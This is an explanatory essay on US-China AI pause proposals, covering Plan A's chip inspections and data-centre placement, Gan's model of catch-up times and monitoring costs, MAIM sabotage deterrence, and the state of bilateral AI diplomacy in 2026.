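Plan A has two pauses. In 2029 the United States and China make their agreement and declare their computing power. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial digest, the whole world then stops training new models, probably under a rule that lets companies keep running existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under common rules, and both countries raise a limit on how capable their AI systems may be, at the same time and at the same rate. The second pause lasts from 2035, when the systems match top human experts, until 2040.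 During this pause, those systems research how to make more capable ones safe.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one. Larsen and his co-authors do not want to wait much longer, because they expect any deal to fail eventually. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for about thirty years and then lapsed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by another co-author, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk were constant.

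A long pause also gives hidden projects more time. The post gives a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to act. This is the judgement of people who favour the plan, and there is no comparable treaty to check it against.

### What inspectors would check

The two governments would first take joint control of new chips and locate the existing ones, largely from sales records and the visible signs of large data centres. They would then move nearly all chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where auditors from the other country could check the monitoring equipment. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

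Plan A would reveal more about research than most chip inspection schemes. Under "total research transparency", companies would publish their training code and algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The trained weights would stay secret, because a covert project could start from them and a terrorist could strip out their safeguards. Data centres that only serve customers would remain private, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

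The paper estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten were less hopeful, expecting about a million of 20.2 million chips, or 5%, to remain unaccounted for. Governments that share their sales records should be able to trace more chips than researchers with public data, but a government that is hiding chips will also falsify its records.

The post separately estimates that a well-run Chinese covert project could divert roughly 0.5% of world compute, and an American one probably about the same. Half a percent of 20.2 million chips is about 100,000. If each performed like an H100, they could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. According to the post, a secret project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even with the full 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed. That timeline depends on how much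 computation a decisive system needs, which nobody knows.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

The plan allows a large expansion of computing power while the deal lasts. Extra chips would let companies use safer but less efficient training methods, and governments can guard chips more easily than they can guard algorithms. But if the deal collapsed, both countries would race with far more chips than they had at the start. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, argues that such a race could be much faster and more dangerous than one without any prior deal. This matters little to someone who already thinks an uncontrolled race is almost certain to end in extinction, but much more to someone who puts that risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips is keeping progress slow.

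The authors' answer is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal dissolved, the following would happen:

1. American and Canadian forces move to take the Chinese data centres, and Chinese forces move to take the American ones.
2. Each owner destroys its chips so that the other cannot have them.
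3. Both countries fall back on smaller "cold storage" stocks of chips, which the agreement has set aside in proportion to the balance of power before the deal.

Kokotajlo also describes fitting the new chips with kill switches that the rival controls. The distant sites would still be useful if the switches failed. The post argues that data centres far from the rival might provoke a battle over them, or survive because they were too much trouble to destroy.

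Plan A reverses the strategic balance of 1946 by putting each country's best plants where that country cannot defend them, so it has little to gain by expelling inspectors. This protects against a government that breaks out of the agreement at its declared sites, the case that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues handles worst.

The audits belong at step 3 on the sovereignty scale, and giving a rival control of the switch comes close to step 5. No international body would gain this power, but Washington might find Chinese control of the switch harder to accept than international control. Canada and Mongolia would host sites that two great powers had promised to fight over or blow up, and in return they would receive money, jobs and a share of the new industry.

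People would still have what they had learned after the chips were destroyed. Both countries would return to their cold-storage chips with years of newly published algorithms, so they could do more with them than before. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, as in the trend Scher and colleagues cite, then after five years the same chips could do what had once taken about 240 times as many. The plan is meant to slow that progress, partly by making secret discoveries unprofitable, but it cannot reverse it.

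The deal also says little about how the two governments would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's compute, but has no decision procedures. Suppose American auditors find a training method that they consider too dangerous but China considers harmless. The two governments can negotiate, or one can end the deal, and both would lose their data centres. Plan A presents the lack of a central regulator as an advantage, because each country could read the other's rules and bargain until they matched. That may work for ordinary differences, but in a serious dispute the fallback is a threat to destroy most of the world's AI chips. This threat is so drastic that a government could probably get away with many smaller violations.

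### How quickly a follower could catch up

A pause also needs to leave each country enough time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this with a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, by picking up methods from the leader. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to copy.

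In the simplest version, the follower's own research has a constant speed, and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. Let *u* be the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader halts. The follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ* months.

Dividing this by the follower's original lag gives

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

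For a follower that relies entirely on its own research, the ratio is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. If diffusion is 3.9 times as fast as its own research, the ratio is 2 and the same lag takes twelve months to close, so the leader can pause for longer than its apparent lead.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as AI improves. He took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the other values to fit them, with diffusion providing 81% of the follower's initial progress. The twelve-month catch-up time is therefore an assumption, and the model is useful for showing how it shrinks.

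Catch-up times shrink because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that starts later begins with the same AI systems but many more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after one year, and 5.74 months if it started after two. The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

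Suppose the leader's inspectors need ten months to discover a secret programme. At the start of the pause they would find it with two months to spare. A year later they would find it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader. Gan's response window is the catch-up time minus whatever time the leader needs to restart its own programme. (The window opens when the secret advance begins, not when someone discovers it.)

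### When both countries would pay for monitoring

Gan gives each outcome a value, in arbitrary units that are the same for both countries. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 before subtracting the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2, while the one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. The condition for cooperation follows from these numbers in four steps.

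1. A country that discovers a secret advance in time will restart its own programme, because racing at 1.0 is better than waiting at 0.6.
2. A cheater that is discovered in time therefore falls from 2.5 to 1.0, and one that succeeds rises from 2.5 to 3.2. In the first condition for deterrence, *L* is 1.5 and *G* is 0.7, so *p* must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.
3. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of a discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. Half the window therefore takes twice the monitoring.
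4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056.

The countries can cooperate if the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. With these values, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months. If the leader can restart at once, the window equals the catch-up time, and after 18.9 months of pause that time falls below 6.89 months.

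| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the two countries could still deter each other, but they would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for it.

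The model also answers Iklé's objection to restoration. The only punishment is a return to the race, which deters violations because both governments consider the race much worse than the pause, so a violator would lose something valuable.

That answer fails if a government does not believe in the danger. Of the 1.5 that each country gains from a pause, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money it does not spend on development. Setting every catastrophe risk in Gan's formula to zero cuts the gain to 0.6 and makes cheating more tempting. The required window is then about 54 months, but the longest one available is 12, so a government that sees AI only as a source of power would not keep this agreement.

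Deterring a rational cheater is also a low standard, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting this to 10% at the start of the pause would take an *m* of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government worried about a reckless rival would want that much monitoring but could not get it on these terms.

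### What moves the deadline

Most changes in Gan's assumptions move the date at which cooperation stops being possible by months rather than years.

| Change from the main example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
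| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's analysis, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of a pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries are then willing to pay for more monitoring and are less tempted to cheat, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

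In the case with cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 is when the model stops applying, not when cooperation collapses. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and by month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

The last row is the most worrying for a US-Chinese deal. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even if it started six months behind. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would be unaffordable at the original cost but affordable at half that cost. If two countries were also equal in capability, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement could work only if a small lead was not decisive. If a lead had to reach twelve months to be decisive, cooperation would last until month 12.4.

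Export controls that slow China's chip industry would therefore lengthen the leader's window, though they might also reduce China's interest in a deal. A limit on chip production would address the problem more directly. Gan's deadline exists because compute keeps growing, so the catch-up time would stay constant if that growth stopped. Scher and colleagues would allow such a limit. Plan A would let compute grow but keep the new chips where a secret programme could not easily use them.

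### What the model leaves out

Gan says his calibration is illustrative. He chose the values of survival and control without evidence, because none exists, and he also invented the cost of monitoring. The dates show how the parts of the problem interact and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The example also pauses development when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, much earlier than Plan A's second pause, so its timings in months don't apply to the five years from 2035 to 2040.

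Two other assumptions favour the agreement. The first is that every discovery is true and public, so neither country has to worry about false alarms or argue over evidence. The second, used in the main example, is that the leader's window stays at twelve months, although growing compute would help a leader cheat too. If the leader's window also shrinks, and twelve months of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, the deadline moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

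Gan's assumption that the follower has won once it passes the frozen leader has the opposite effect. In his own calibration, a leader that waited the full 36 months and then restarted would still be first to build systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The follower's lead would therefore be temporary, and it would matter only if the follower could do something decisive with it.

The threat to restart also becomes less credible as AI becomes more dangerous. In the main example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Under the AI Futures Project's more pessimistic figures, the risk is about 80%, and the leader would rather fall behind than race. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have reduced the danger. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

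The model's cost of monitoring covers resources such as staff and equipment but leaves out the security risks of transparency. Inspectors who map a country's data centres also give its rival a list of targets to bomb. Published algorithms can help a secret project, and the Plan A post gives rough estimates of this effect for three levels of openness.

| Level of openness | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public and wider government |
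|---|---|---|
| Companies publish code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Plan A's openness would presumably speed up diffusion and leave less time to respond, though it might also make cheating cheaper to detect. A government deciding whether to sign would have to add this lost time to the price of monitoring. Leaving it out could change the result, because no agreement is possible at twice the price Gan assumes.

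### Sabotage without an agreement

Governments could also try to deter each other without a treaty. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the idea that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI will provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project. The name is based on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. Proponents argue that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, because advanced AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

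A rival would have an escalation ladder of increasingly open measures:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly damage the training, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or aircraft destroy the data centre.
5. The rival threatens other targets, and the dispute becomes a wider conflict.

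MAIM addresses both conditions for deterrence by removing the delay of a council vote and trying to make the violation fail. Unlike Gan's restart, sabotage does not require the responding country to build a dangerous system of its own.

The first difficulty is knowing when to act. Ordinary AI development and a bid for dominance use the same buildings, and the decisive advance might be a software change that takes days. Proponents reply that big projects need visible data centres and employ many people whom spies can reach. They also think rivals can act on strong suspicion before the last step. Acting earlier leaves more time but makes mistakes more likely. Before the 2003 invasion, for example, American officials were wrongly confident that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges.

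Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government for long. A project with a million H100-equivalents split equally among five sites needs 12 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If attackers disable four sites, the fifth can still finish the run in about 58 days, a delay of less than seven weeks. A government that expected such an attack could disperse its chips further or put them underground. Proponents answer that such construction takes years, that rivals would notice it, and that cyberattacks can reach a buried data centre. This reply is reasonable for the largest sites, but it weakens as the number of chips needed for a dangerous system falls.

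The most serious objection is that an attack on American or Chinese soil could lead to nuclear war. To reduce this risk, proponents want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, begin with measures that cause little damage, and build data centres far from cities. These steps would help, but they can limit escalation only if both sides understand them the same way. The United States and Soviet Union spent decades developing such an understanding about nuclear weapons. A government that loses a training run to an unexplained fault may also mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

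MAIM only deters a country from trying to get far ahead of the other. If both countries advance at about the same speed, neither has an obvious reason to sabotage the other, and both may build systems that nobody can control. A pause would have to come from an agreement, although the fear of sabotage might give the leading country a reason to negotiate one.

### The data-centre strikes of March 2026

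In March 2026, strikes hit data centres in the Middle East. Data centres are large, fixed targets that depend on outside power and cooling, so a country with missiles or drones can stop the work without destroying every chip. The strikes make the threat in Plan A to destroy data centres in Canada and Mongolia more plausible, at least technically.

These strikes are weak evidence for MAIM as a deterrent. Nothing suggests that the attackers were trying to stop a forbidden training run, so the strikes do not show that one government can tell when another's project has become dangerous. They also do not show that attackers could find a secret site. As with the partial sabotage described above, an operator that loses one data centre may be able to move its work to another.

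Above all, the strikes took place far from the United States and China, so they cannot show how either would react to the destruction of a data centre on its own territory, or whether fear of such an attack would deter either. Both governments now have good reason to protect their most important sites, and better air defences would weaken the threat that MAIM relies on.

### Where diplomacy stands

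The United States and China have begun talking about AI safety but have not agreed to any pause. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which describes the omission as telling.

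American experts disagreed about how much to attempt. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) discussed a modest approach he called "AI safety in parallel". The Center for American Progress hoped for more from the presidents' September meeting, including a joint statement, and argued that the two countries could create time for safety work to catch up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected Beijing not to negotiate in good faith. He recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure from export controls.

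Plan A depends on China wanting a tie because it is behind, so McGuire's pressure could in principle help. But Beijing could also take that pressure as a sign that the United States only wants to keep its lead.

On 25 September, after the two presidents met again, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

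An incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. A government that suspected sabotage could ask about it before retaliating, and one whose AI system had attacked foreign computers by accident could say so. But the channel would give neither country a right to inspect the other's data centres, and a government that was cheating could use it to lie.

Researchers have gone somewhat further than the governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western experts. It examines how to turn general aims into concrete claims that another country can check. For instance, an inspector has something to measure if a country promises not to train above a certain amount of compute, but not if it only promises to develop AI responsibly.

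Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. They also want the two countries to develop verification technology in a way both can trust. If this made monitoring cheaper, it could extend a pause by a year or more, according to Gan's model. The two governments would still have to decide what each could do to the other after finding a violation.
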